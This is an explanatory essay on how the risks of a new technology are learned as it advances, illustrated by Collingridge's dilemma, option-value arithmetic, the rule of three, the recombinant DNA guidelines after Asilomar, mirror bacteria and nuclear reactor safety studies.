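# Learning about a technology's risks and benefits as its frontier advances

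## Why some effects of a technology are learned only by building and using it

A new technology's makers can calculate some of its benefits and harms in advance, but others come to light only once people build and use it. As the technology's frontier (the most advanced level it has reached, in development or in use) moves, firms, users and regulators learn things they could not have learned from any earlier study. For example, a drug's side effect that strikes one patient in five thousand will probably not appear in a trial of three hundred people, but it may well appear in the first year of sales, when the drug already has many users. The problem is worse for some other technologies, because nobody can undo the step that produced the knowledge.

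### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his main example, the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Now the harms are well known, but change is slow and expensive.

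Collingridge used the word "entrenchment" for the difficulty of changing a technology late in its development. Other technologies come to depend on the new one, so changing it means changing many others. Genus and Stirling list the features he took as signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. Politics adds to the difficulty, because a technology already has defenders by the time its harms appear. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and to fall on everyone.

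Collingridge thought better forecasting would not help, because the people who steer a young technology decide under ignorance, with no sound basis for putting probabilities on outcomes. He thought the best they could do was to prefer "corrigible" decisions, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to repair. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some estimate of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. This seems right, as does his further argument that most technologies sit somewhere between total ignorance and full knowledge. For example, nobody in 1908 could forecast the effects of the car, but people in 1990 could forecast a fair amount about the electric car.

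### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes most of the successes of environmental regulation to the fact that new technologies can do harm in familiar ways. Anyone who knows the fuel can estimate much of what a new engine will emit, and chemists already know what many of those emissions do. Forecasts fail when the mechanism of harm is unknown. Scientists worked out how car exhaust forms smog, and how chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, only after cars and chlorofluorocarbons were in mass use. Forecasts also fail when the effect depends on how people respond. Owners of more efficient cars drive more, which can undo up to a third of the fuel saving, and inspecting a smartphone would not have shown how it affects road safety. Benefits can be just as hard to foresee. *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a paper from the Federal Reserve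 Bank of Boston, calls the range of uses that people found for the laser in 30 years "truly breathtaking".

A technology's dangers can come from development (building and testing it) or deployment (putting it into users' hands), and this affects how easily they can be estimated and controlled. When physicists were building new particle accelerators at Brookhaven on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva, a few experts thought it worth seriously assessing whether the collisions could set off a process that destroyed the Earth. That could have happened without any product reaching users. Dangers of this sort are very hard to estimate but fairly easy to control, since a handful of funders and a small community of researchers decide whether the work goes ahead. When the harm comes from deployment, as with cars, people have much more experience to learn from, but control has to reach millions of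 users.

A further distinction concerns what produces the knowledge. Learning by doing means gaining knowledge of harms and benefits because people develop or use the technology further. Learning by waiting means gaining it as time passes while the technology stays at the same level. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call these "dependent" and "independent" learning. Their example of the dependent kind is oil off the California coast: a company finds out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities by drilling exploratory wells. Their example of the independent kind is a wild area whose plants may have medicinal value. Biologists can study the plants while the developer does nothing, and clearing the land would add no information. (Waiting is shorthand here, since somebody still has to do the research.)

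Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was often the more relevant kind, though they called this an empirical question. They were writing about land and wildlife, and their judgement probably applies less well to technologies whose harms arise through unknown mechanisms or users' behaviour, because there is little to study until somebody uses the technology.

### Irreversibility and option value

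A step in developing or adopting a technology is irreversible if it can't be undone once it proves harmful. Two papers analyze how irreversibility should affect decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development when information about its consequences would arrive later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris whose construction would destroy public forests. Analysts of such projects often replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and compared the averages. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible choices more often than is optimal, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

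What the shortcut leaves out is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, who admits to having used the shortcut himself, gives the formula for two periods. Write D for the second-period benefit of having developed, P for the second-period benefit of having preserved, and E for an expected value. Then

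option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

In the term to the left of the minus sign, the decision-maker learns the truth and then picks the better option. In the term to the right, the decision-maker picks whichever option looks better on average and keeps it. Choosing after learning can never do worse on average, so option value is never negative. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the three conditions it requires: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes acting on this idea as paying a premium to keep flexibility while new information comes in, and finds the idea implicit in the US National Environmental Policy Act. Irreversible steps can still be justified. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step, and that one then weighs those benefits against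 the costs as usual.

A small example shows how much the source of information matters. Full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. With probability 0.3, the technology also does harm of 3 in each period of full use, for a net loss of 2. One period of full use is therefore worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 on average. Benefits and harms are proportional to the scale of use, and a gain in period two counts as much as a gain in period one.

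| Choice in period one | How the truth comes out | Period one + period two | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fully, with no way back | Makes no difference | 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wait | With time | 0 + (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) | 0.7 |
| Wait | Only through use | 0 + 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Irreversible trial at one-tenth scale | Through the trial | 0.01 + (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2) | 0.65 |
| Full use, with a way back | Through use | 0.1 + (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) | 0.8 |

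Building at once is worth 0.2 because a builder who discovers the harm can do nothing about it. Waiting is worth 0.7 if the developer learns over time whether the technology is safe, since it then builds only a safe one. An analyst who used averages would value waiting at 0.1 and so would choose to build at once. The option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which equals the expected loss that waiting avoids, a 0.3 chance of a net harm of 2.

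All of this assumes that the developer will learn the answer over time, even without using the technology. If only use reveals it, a developer who waits knows nothing new in period two, builds at the same odds as before, and has given up a period of use worth 0.1. Waiting is then the worst choice in the table, although the technology and the odds are unchanged.

The trial does well because it is small and shows whether the technology is safe. An irreversible trial at scale s earns 0.1s in period one. In period two, the developer expands a safe technology to full use, which adds 0.7, but is stuck with a harmful one at scale s, which subtracts 0.3 × 2s. The total is 0.7 − 0.5s, so the best trial is the smallest one that still gives the answer. Fisher and Hanemann make the general point that the right amount of early development depends on how much information each amount produces. Suppose the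 one-tenth trial gives the answer only with some probability r and otherwise provides no information. Its value falls to 0.11 + 0.54r, which is higher than the value of building at once only if r is above one in six.

If the trial can be reversed, the same arithmetic favours a larger one. A reversible trial at scale s is worth 0.7 + 0.1s, and full use gives the 0.8 in the table. This result requires the harm to be reversible as well as the use. If the harm continued after the developer switched the technology off, as it might with a released organism that keeps spreading, switching off would gain nothing and the value of full use would drop back to 0.2. Being able to undo full use is therefore worth giving up at most 0.6, the difference between the two values. If the probability of harm were 0.03 instead of 0.3, that ability would be worth 0.06, a tenth as much, which illustrates Croy's objection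 to Collingridge.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

In the example the truth arrives all at once. Usually the evidence that a technology is safe is a run of uses in which nothing happened, and the run has to be fairly long before it says much. In Bayesian terms, the probability someone gives to a claim before the evidence is the prior and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Take the prior of 0.3 that the technology is harmful, and suppose that a harmful technology causes an accident with probability q in each trial while a safe one never does. After n trials without an accident, the posterior is

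0.3(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [0.3(1 − q)ⁿ + 0.7].

Suppose a technology has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and that if it is harmful, each trial has a 1 in 100 chance of revealing the harm. The probability that it is harmful falls to about 14 percent after 100 trials without visible harm and to about 2 percent after 300. If the chance per trial is instead 1 in 1,000, the probability is still 24 percent after 300 such trials. Economists call this a bad-news process, in which any harm appears suddenly and each step without it raises confidence in safety a little. The size of that increase should depend on how likely a harmful technology would have been to reveal harm by now.

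The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the risk of an event that has not yet occurred, without assuming a prior. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and derives it for surgeons. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of n trials in a row without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest risk compatible with that record at the 95 percent level, which is very close to 3/n for n above about 30. Even at n = 20, the rule gives 15 percent, against an exact 14. So 300 trials without an event support the claim that the risk is at most 1 in 100, and a claim of at most 1 in 1,000 needs 3,000.

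Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The rule gives a bound of 12% after 25 operations without such an injury. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such a technique the method of choice based on a single study.

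But an upper bound is a poor estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulators' use of the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that such caution can backfire when someone uses the bound in a further calculation or decision. They prefer that analysts put what they already know into the prior. Analysts who claim to know nothing must still choose among several standard priors for ignorance, which give different estimates. After 300 trials in which the effect never occurs, a flat prior gives an expected risk of about 1 in 300, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 1 in 600. Collingridge would have said that no prior for a really new technology deserves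 trust. But anyone who allows or forbids the next step is acting on some view of the odds, and it is better to write that view down so that others can dispute it.

Both methods also assume that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harms, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A two-year record, however large, will not show harms that take ten years to appear. Detection also depends on who is looking. Genus and Stirling cite Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

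The assumption that trials are alike causes the most trouble at a frontier. Three thousand uses without incident at one level of a technology are some evidence about the next use at that level, but much weaker evidence about the first use at a higher level, where a new danger may begin. For a step like switching on a more powerful accelerator, there may be only one trial, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that one can still attribute a good outcome to luck.

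### What makes a good frontier index

To judge how strong the evidence from a record without accidents is, people need to know how far the technology advanced over that period. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was never very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". A frontier index, which is a measurable quantity that shows how far the frontier has moved, provides the missing scale. Some indices count exposure, such as the miles a fleet of driverless cars has driven or the years reactors have run, and these counts provide the n in the rule of three. Others grade the level of the technology, such as the containment level of a biology laboratory or the computing power used to train an AI model. These grades help show whether past trials resemble the next one.

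A good index must be measurable before anyone knows which harm to look for, preferably by people other than the developer. Croy observes that nobody in 1908 could have monitored the air for pollution from cars. A clerk could, however, have counted the cars. Measurement is hardest where a single name covers many different activities. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as examples, and warns that when regulators use a fixed definition of such a field, developers can make small changes to fall outside it.

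The index also has to track both danger and benefit. If it rises with benefit alone, limiting it gives up a lot of benefit without protecting anyone. The relation can also change over time. For example, a given number of miles driven produces less pollution now that engines are cleaner. An index that tracked danger well ten years ago may need recalibrating, and the data for that come from the same learning by doing that the index is supposed to guide.

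Finally, the index has to change before the harm occurs. A count of deaths is measurable and tracks harm closely, but it rises only after people have died. The warning regulators need depends on how long they take to notice a change, agree on a response and enforce it. If an index doubles every year and a rule takes two years to write, the index will have quadrupled by the time the rule takes effect.

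## How the rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed as research went on

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. They then put it into a cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. The DNA usually enters on a plasmid (a small loop of DNA separate from the bacterial chromosome) or in a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). Researchers first reported the technique in 1972. Over the next ten years, scientists halted part of this work, restarted it under strict rules, and then loosened the rules step by step.

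### From a voluntary halt to graded rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to warn him about putting such a virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules on this research.

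By July 1974 the worry had spread to the whole technique. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay some worthwhile science. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt.

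About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. They agreed that most experiments should go ahead, behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that protection should be strictest at the start and then be adjusted as methods improved and estimates of the risk changed. They also listed questions nobody could yet answer, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors and whether phages carrying animal genes can infect animals. Molecular biologists did not usually study these questions, so ordinary cloning would not have answered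 them. The organisers therefore asked for joint work with specialists in bacterial infection.

In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and other federal agencies adopted them. Private companies did not have to follow them, but many did. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) describes the scheme, which combined two scales.

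The levels of physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory with good standard practice. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept the whole laboratory at low pressure so that air flowed inward. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

The biological scale, EK1 to EK3, ranked organisms by how poorly they would survive if they escaped. EK1 combined K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, with plasmids or phages that do not spread easily. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium, plasmid or phage, then show in laboratory tests that a gene placed on the plasmid or phage survived outside special conditions less than once in 100 million times. EK3 also required tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

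Every experiment needed a level on both scales. Experiments with random fragments of bird DNA required P3 and EK2. Those with primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system by January 1977, so experiments with primate DNA in practice required P4 facilities, which few laboratories had. NIH banned some work, including experiments with DNA from dangerous pathogens or genes for very potent toxins, and any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. It also limited cultures to 10 litres if the DNA was known to make a harmful product, although its advisory committee could grant exceptions.

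One advantage of using the containment level as a frontier index was that a local safety committee could check it before the experiment, without knowing which harm to look for. But it measured the precautions an experiment required, and NIH set those by guesswork. Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might work in people and its tissues might harbour human viruses, though nobody had seen either cause harm. NIH could correct a bad guess by lowering an experiment's level, which allowed many more laboratories to do it. Individual researchers could also earn a reduction. For example, those who purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes could drop one step on either containment scale.

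### What changed minds

In June 1977 a group of experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on whether K-12 could settle in the gut or pass its plasmids to bacteria that live there, and whether added DNA could make it cause disease. Talbot of NIH reported in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the group agreed K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it a pathogen. The inserted DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, in a bacterium that already has thousands. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) used the Falmouth proceedings as a primary source for its own assessment of the strain.

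Much of this evidence was older than the workshop. Singer had already noted in a 1977 summary that K-12 does not usually establish itself in a healthy bowel, though it survives the passage through. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, had presented evidence that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson adds that an Asilomar working group had made similar calculations, but that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on them. When Anderson asked which members of that group had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience. So Falmouth was mostly a case of learning by waiting, and some of the wait was avoidable, because the people who could have settled the question weren't running the debate.

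After Falmouth, scientists had still not settled whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could infect an animal. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested this directly with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. Their group put the complete viral DNA into plasmids and phages grown in weakened K-12, gave the products to mice by mouth or injection, and checked for infection. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to put off this kind of experiment, and the 1976 guidelines allowed it only under the strictest combinations of containment.

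Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) also tested the viral DNA by itself, in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice, and animals that ate microgram quantities of it did not become infected. Cloning reduced the danger further in most tests, and live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect mice. The main exception was phages carrying two copies of the viral DNA end to end, which could infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than the virus itself.

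Most biologists found the results reassuring. Some critics drew the opposite conclusion: phages carrying polyoma DNA do not occur in nature, so cloning had created a new way to infect an animal. Both readings fit the data, since cloning was clearly a safer way to handle polyoma DNA than using the virus, which was the comparison the experiment made, but it still posed some danger compared with K-12 that carries no viral DNA.

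Ordinary cloning research also provided an unplanned reason for confidence. In 1977 researchers discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and other complex organisms. An animal cell copies the whole gene into RNA and cuts the introns out before making the protein. Bacteria usually can't do this, so a bacterium that receives a random piece of animal DNA will rarely make a working animal protein from it. One of the main worries about animal genes at Asilomar had been that a bacterium would use one to make a toxic product. The discovery showed that such accidents were less likely than feared, but a researcher could still deliberately give bacteria a version of the gene without introns. Scientists soon got bacteria to make human insulin this way.

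Permitted research also produced a long record without accidents. In 1983, Talbot cited more than ten years of experiments and millions of clones in thousands of laboratories, with no demonstrated hazard. Under the rule of three, even one million trials without a harmful event would put the risk below about 1 in 300,000 per trial. But most of the experiments used a harmless host, E. coli K-12, behind at least some barriers, so they are good evidence about cloning in K-12 under those conditions and much weaker evidence about other organisms or deliberate release.

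### From evidence to looser rules

NIH made its first large revision in December 1978. The changes up to 1982, with the evidence available for each, were as follows.

| Date | What NIH relaxed | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for experiments in general; exemption for those with the lowest potential hazard | Falmouth's conclusions on K-12; meetings in 1978 on viruses and plant pathogens |
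| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments | Falmouth, and risk experiments such as the polyoma tests |
| Around 1980 | Approval of some cultures above 10 litres, for products such as human insulin | The advisory committee's study of each company's proposal |
| Up to August 1982 | Many more exemptions, lower containment and fewer prior approvals | NIH's programme of risk experiments, and the growing record without accidents |

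Talbot credits the risk experiments with only part of the relaxation and does not match each change in the rules to a result, so some of the later pairings of changes with results are based on dates. The January 1980 change mattered most in practice, because about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions*, from a later version of the guidelines, exempts most K-12 experiments altogether.

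At first, the rules changed slowly in response to evidence. Eighteen months passed between Falmouth and the December 1978 revision. NIH published drafts in September 1977 and July 1978, mailed the second to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. But the revision set up a procedure for further changes. Anyone could now propose one, NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee met, and the committee debated it in public. From then on, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. Economists would call this an adaptive cap, a limit that changes as knowledge comes in.

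Luck helped NIH relax the rules as research went on. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached the floor of either house. If one had passed with the containment levels written into it, each relaxation might have needed a new act. Without a law, however, NIH could not compel private companies to follow its rules. It is also unknown whether NIH could have tightened the rules as quickly as it loosened them, since no accident forced it to try.

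### Whether the caution was worth it

Talbot concluded that scientists had overestimated the hazards at first. By the end of 1979, Berg similarly doubted that his group would have raised the alarm in the same way if it had known that nearly everyone would use K-12 and plasmids that cannot spread on their own. The precautions also kept one company from working with mammalian DNA and with *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce many antibiotics, according to a press clipping enclosed with Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*. The guidelines required P4 facilities and a certified safe host for this work, and the company had neither.

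Fredrickson defends the people at Asilomar by arguing that the absence of harm over the following 15 years should not count against them, because they could not have known about it. He would also exclude the benefits that nobody could yet foresee. This seems the right way to judge the decision, and it is the reasoning behind option value. But the delay after Falmouth is harder to justify on these grounds than the halt. The halt lasted seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, so it held back little research. After Falmouth, NIH already had most of the evidence on K-12 that it would use.

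Even a long halt would not have given the same reassurance. The Falmouth review could have been done during a halt, but the polyoma result required someone to do one of the experiments that people feared. Fredrickson makes the same point about Asilomar, where participants wanted to restrict the experiments that would have to supply the answers. NIH resolved this by allowing the polyoma tests at the highest level of containment. That worked because the scientists could stop the experiment and destroy the material if it proved dangerous.

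Other critics object that the Asilomar organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety. During the meeting, members of the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the public had to take part. The group's *Dealing With Experts* widened the debate from accidents to the claimed benefits, the probable uses and who should control them. Stanford had already applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the halt.

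The historian Susan Wright doubts that the evidence alone led to the looser rules. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) used official records and less accessible papers to trace the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. According to the magazine Grist, she charges that the scientists planning the risk experiments chose weakened bacteria over known pathogens partly for political effect. In a transcript of their meeting, one participant describes the choice as "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The claim about publication looks overstated, since the group published its hamster tumour tests in *Science* in September 1979. The point about the choice of bacteria is stronger, because a test with weakened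 K-12 can justify looser rules for that strain but provides little evidence about hardier ones.

Wider participation may not have changed the rules much. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. NIH later brought more outsiders onto its own advisory committee, which had begun with 14 scientists. By the end of 1978 the committee had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

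The dispute was still going on fifty years after Asilomar. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with Berg's reluctance to say whether he regretted speaking out, given the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed. The Distillations podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025) discusses whether scientists have a responsibility to consider how others might use their work, which is closer to the critics' question than to the one answered at Asilomar.

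### Advice against building mirror bacteria

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists gave very different advice about another organism, the mirror bacterium, in an article in *Science*. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. No one has made one, and the scientists thought doing so was at least a decade away. They feared that the immune defences of people, animals and plants would often fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the phages and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. Although some of them had earlier hoped to build mirror cells, they advised that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, and that funders should not support attempts to, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would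 be safe.

The reasons for going ahead with K-12 do not apply to mirror bacteria. Researchers had grown K-12 for half a century and knew how poorly it did in the gut, but no one has any experience with mirror bacteria. A single escape of mirror bacteria might also be irreversible, unlike the polyoma tests. Adamala and her co-authors did not think that physical barriers or built-in weaknesses could make the risk acceptable. Stopping early would cause fairly little disruption, because few laboratories are working towards a mirror cell and no industry depends on one.

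Scientists can still learn a good deal without building a mirror bacterium. They can, for example, expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins or test whether ordinary enzymes can break such molecules down. The 2024 article did not call for limits on mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed how close the work should come to creating a living mirror cell. A hard case is the mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It would make mirror molecules much easier to produce and study, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium.

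## What accident-free nuclear operation can and cannot show

A reactor-year is one nuclear reactor running for one year. Outsiders can count reactor-years from public records, which is an advantage in a frontier index. But a year at a small early plant adds as much to the total as a year at a large modern one, so the count doesn't show whether the next reactor resembles the earlier ones.

The most important accident here is a core melt, in which at least some of the fuel overheats and melts. A core melt can release large amounts of radioactivity, though it often does not. Regulators had to license reactors long before they had seen enough core melts to estimate how often they happen.

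### Calculating the odds of an accident nobody had seen

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident at a nuclear plant could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of one at around one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission also admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

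By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed a better method, the fault tree. The commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, and its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed a three-year project to calculate the odds of an accident. Its report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is also known as WASH-1400.

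Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Each path ends in either a safe shutdown or a melted core. A fault tree supplies the odds at a branch. It starts from the failure of one system and works backwards to the faulty pumps, stuck valves, maintenance errors and operator errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on pumps and valves, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if no such system had ever failed.

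Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. That sequence of failures would melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years, and adding up all such sequences gives the total. Multiplying gives too low a figure if the same cause, such as an earthquake, can both burst the pipe and disable the cooling. The total is also too low if the analysts have missed a sequence. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of sequences and thought an important omission unlikely, but conceded that it could not prove the list complete.

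The team estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. This implied a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year among the 100 reactors it expected the United States to have by about 1980. The team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant, and put the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year. Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review. An NRC history concludes that the data were limited and that the summary sounded more certain than the team had reason to be.

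### What the quiet years were worth

When the study came out, American commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record supported a rate of at most 3 melts in 200 reactor-years, or about 1 in 67. The study's estimate was 300 times lower. To support it from operating experience alone, the industry would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, which would take 100 reactors 600 years.

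About 50 plants were running in 1975 and more were opening, so the total had probably reached about 400 reactor-years by early 1979. That would have lowered the bound only to about 1 in 130. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, twenty times the estimate, there would still have been a 67 percent chance of seeing no melt by then.

The record was also clean only because it left out small reactors and those not cooled by water. By 1969, cores had at least partly melted at two sodium-cooled reactors in California and Michigan, a small army reactor in Idaho, and gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France. Rasmussen's team considered only large water-cooled reactors because it expected other designs to supply little American electricity that decade. That choice was sensible for estimating the risk of American plants, but anyone estimating how often a new kind of reactor surprises engineers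 would need to count those five accidents.

On 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped. If core melts occurred at a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years was 2 percent. At 1 in 1,000, it was 33 percent. The accident therefore favoured the higher rate by a factor of about 17, whereas 400 reactor-years without a melt would have favoured the lower rate by a factor of 1.5. A bad-news process typically produces such lopsided evidence.

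The accident at Three Mile Island revived interest in the method rather than discrediting it. Minogue (1983) argued in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memo, that analysts could readily have predicted the general sequence of events. They did a poor job of modelling an operator actively doing the wrong thing.

### Learning from near misses

In 1978, the outside reviewers recommended that the NRC apply the same kind of analysis to precursors, events that could form part of a chain leading to severe core damage. The NRC started in the summer of 1979. It already had the data because operators had to report safety failures. Sattison (2004) notes in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that inspectors stationed at every plant make a missing report easy to detect.

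Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. For each one, they used an event tree to estimate the probability of severe core damage, given what had failed and what still worked. The probability was at least 1 in 1,000 for 52 of them. They assigned Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because the damage happened. They assigned 0.39 to a 1975 cable fire that disabled several safety systems at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and 0.25 to a 1978 light bulb incident that cut off much of the instrumentation at Rancho Seco in California. Together, those two near misses were equivalent to 0.64 of an accident.

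The estimate for the whole period was 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the rate of core melts estimated in the Reactor Safety Study. Severe damage is a slightly broader category than a melt. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. According to the preface, the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

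The strongest challenge came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators had founded after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. INPO's reviewers concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. They gave operators more credit for improvising and allowed for repairs made since the accidents. They also added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from the added years, which lowered the estimated rate whether or not reactors had become safer.

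For Browns Ferry, INPO put the chance of severe damage below 0.4 percent, about a hundredth of the original figure. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) attributes much of the gap to judgements about whether people could have restored the failed equipment. For example, the original analysts treated the loss of high-pressure cooling as certain, while INPO gave it a 5 percent chance. Basin and colleagues worked for the company that had done much of the precursor study, but they too advised against using its overall rate to predict future accidents. They thought the study ranked near misses reasonably well, and engineers needed that ranking to decide what to fix.

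Near misses also let people test individual estimates in the Reactor Safety Study. The study had estimated that the backup system supplying water to the steam generators would fail about 4 times in 100,000 demands. The precursor study estimated 110 failures in 100,000, and even INPO estimated about 20. The comparison is rough, because the reliability of these systems varied up to a hundredfold between plants. Still, a record without core melts, however long, would not have shown that this system needed attention.

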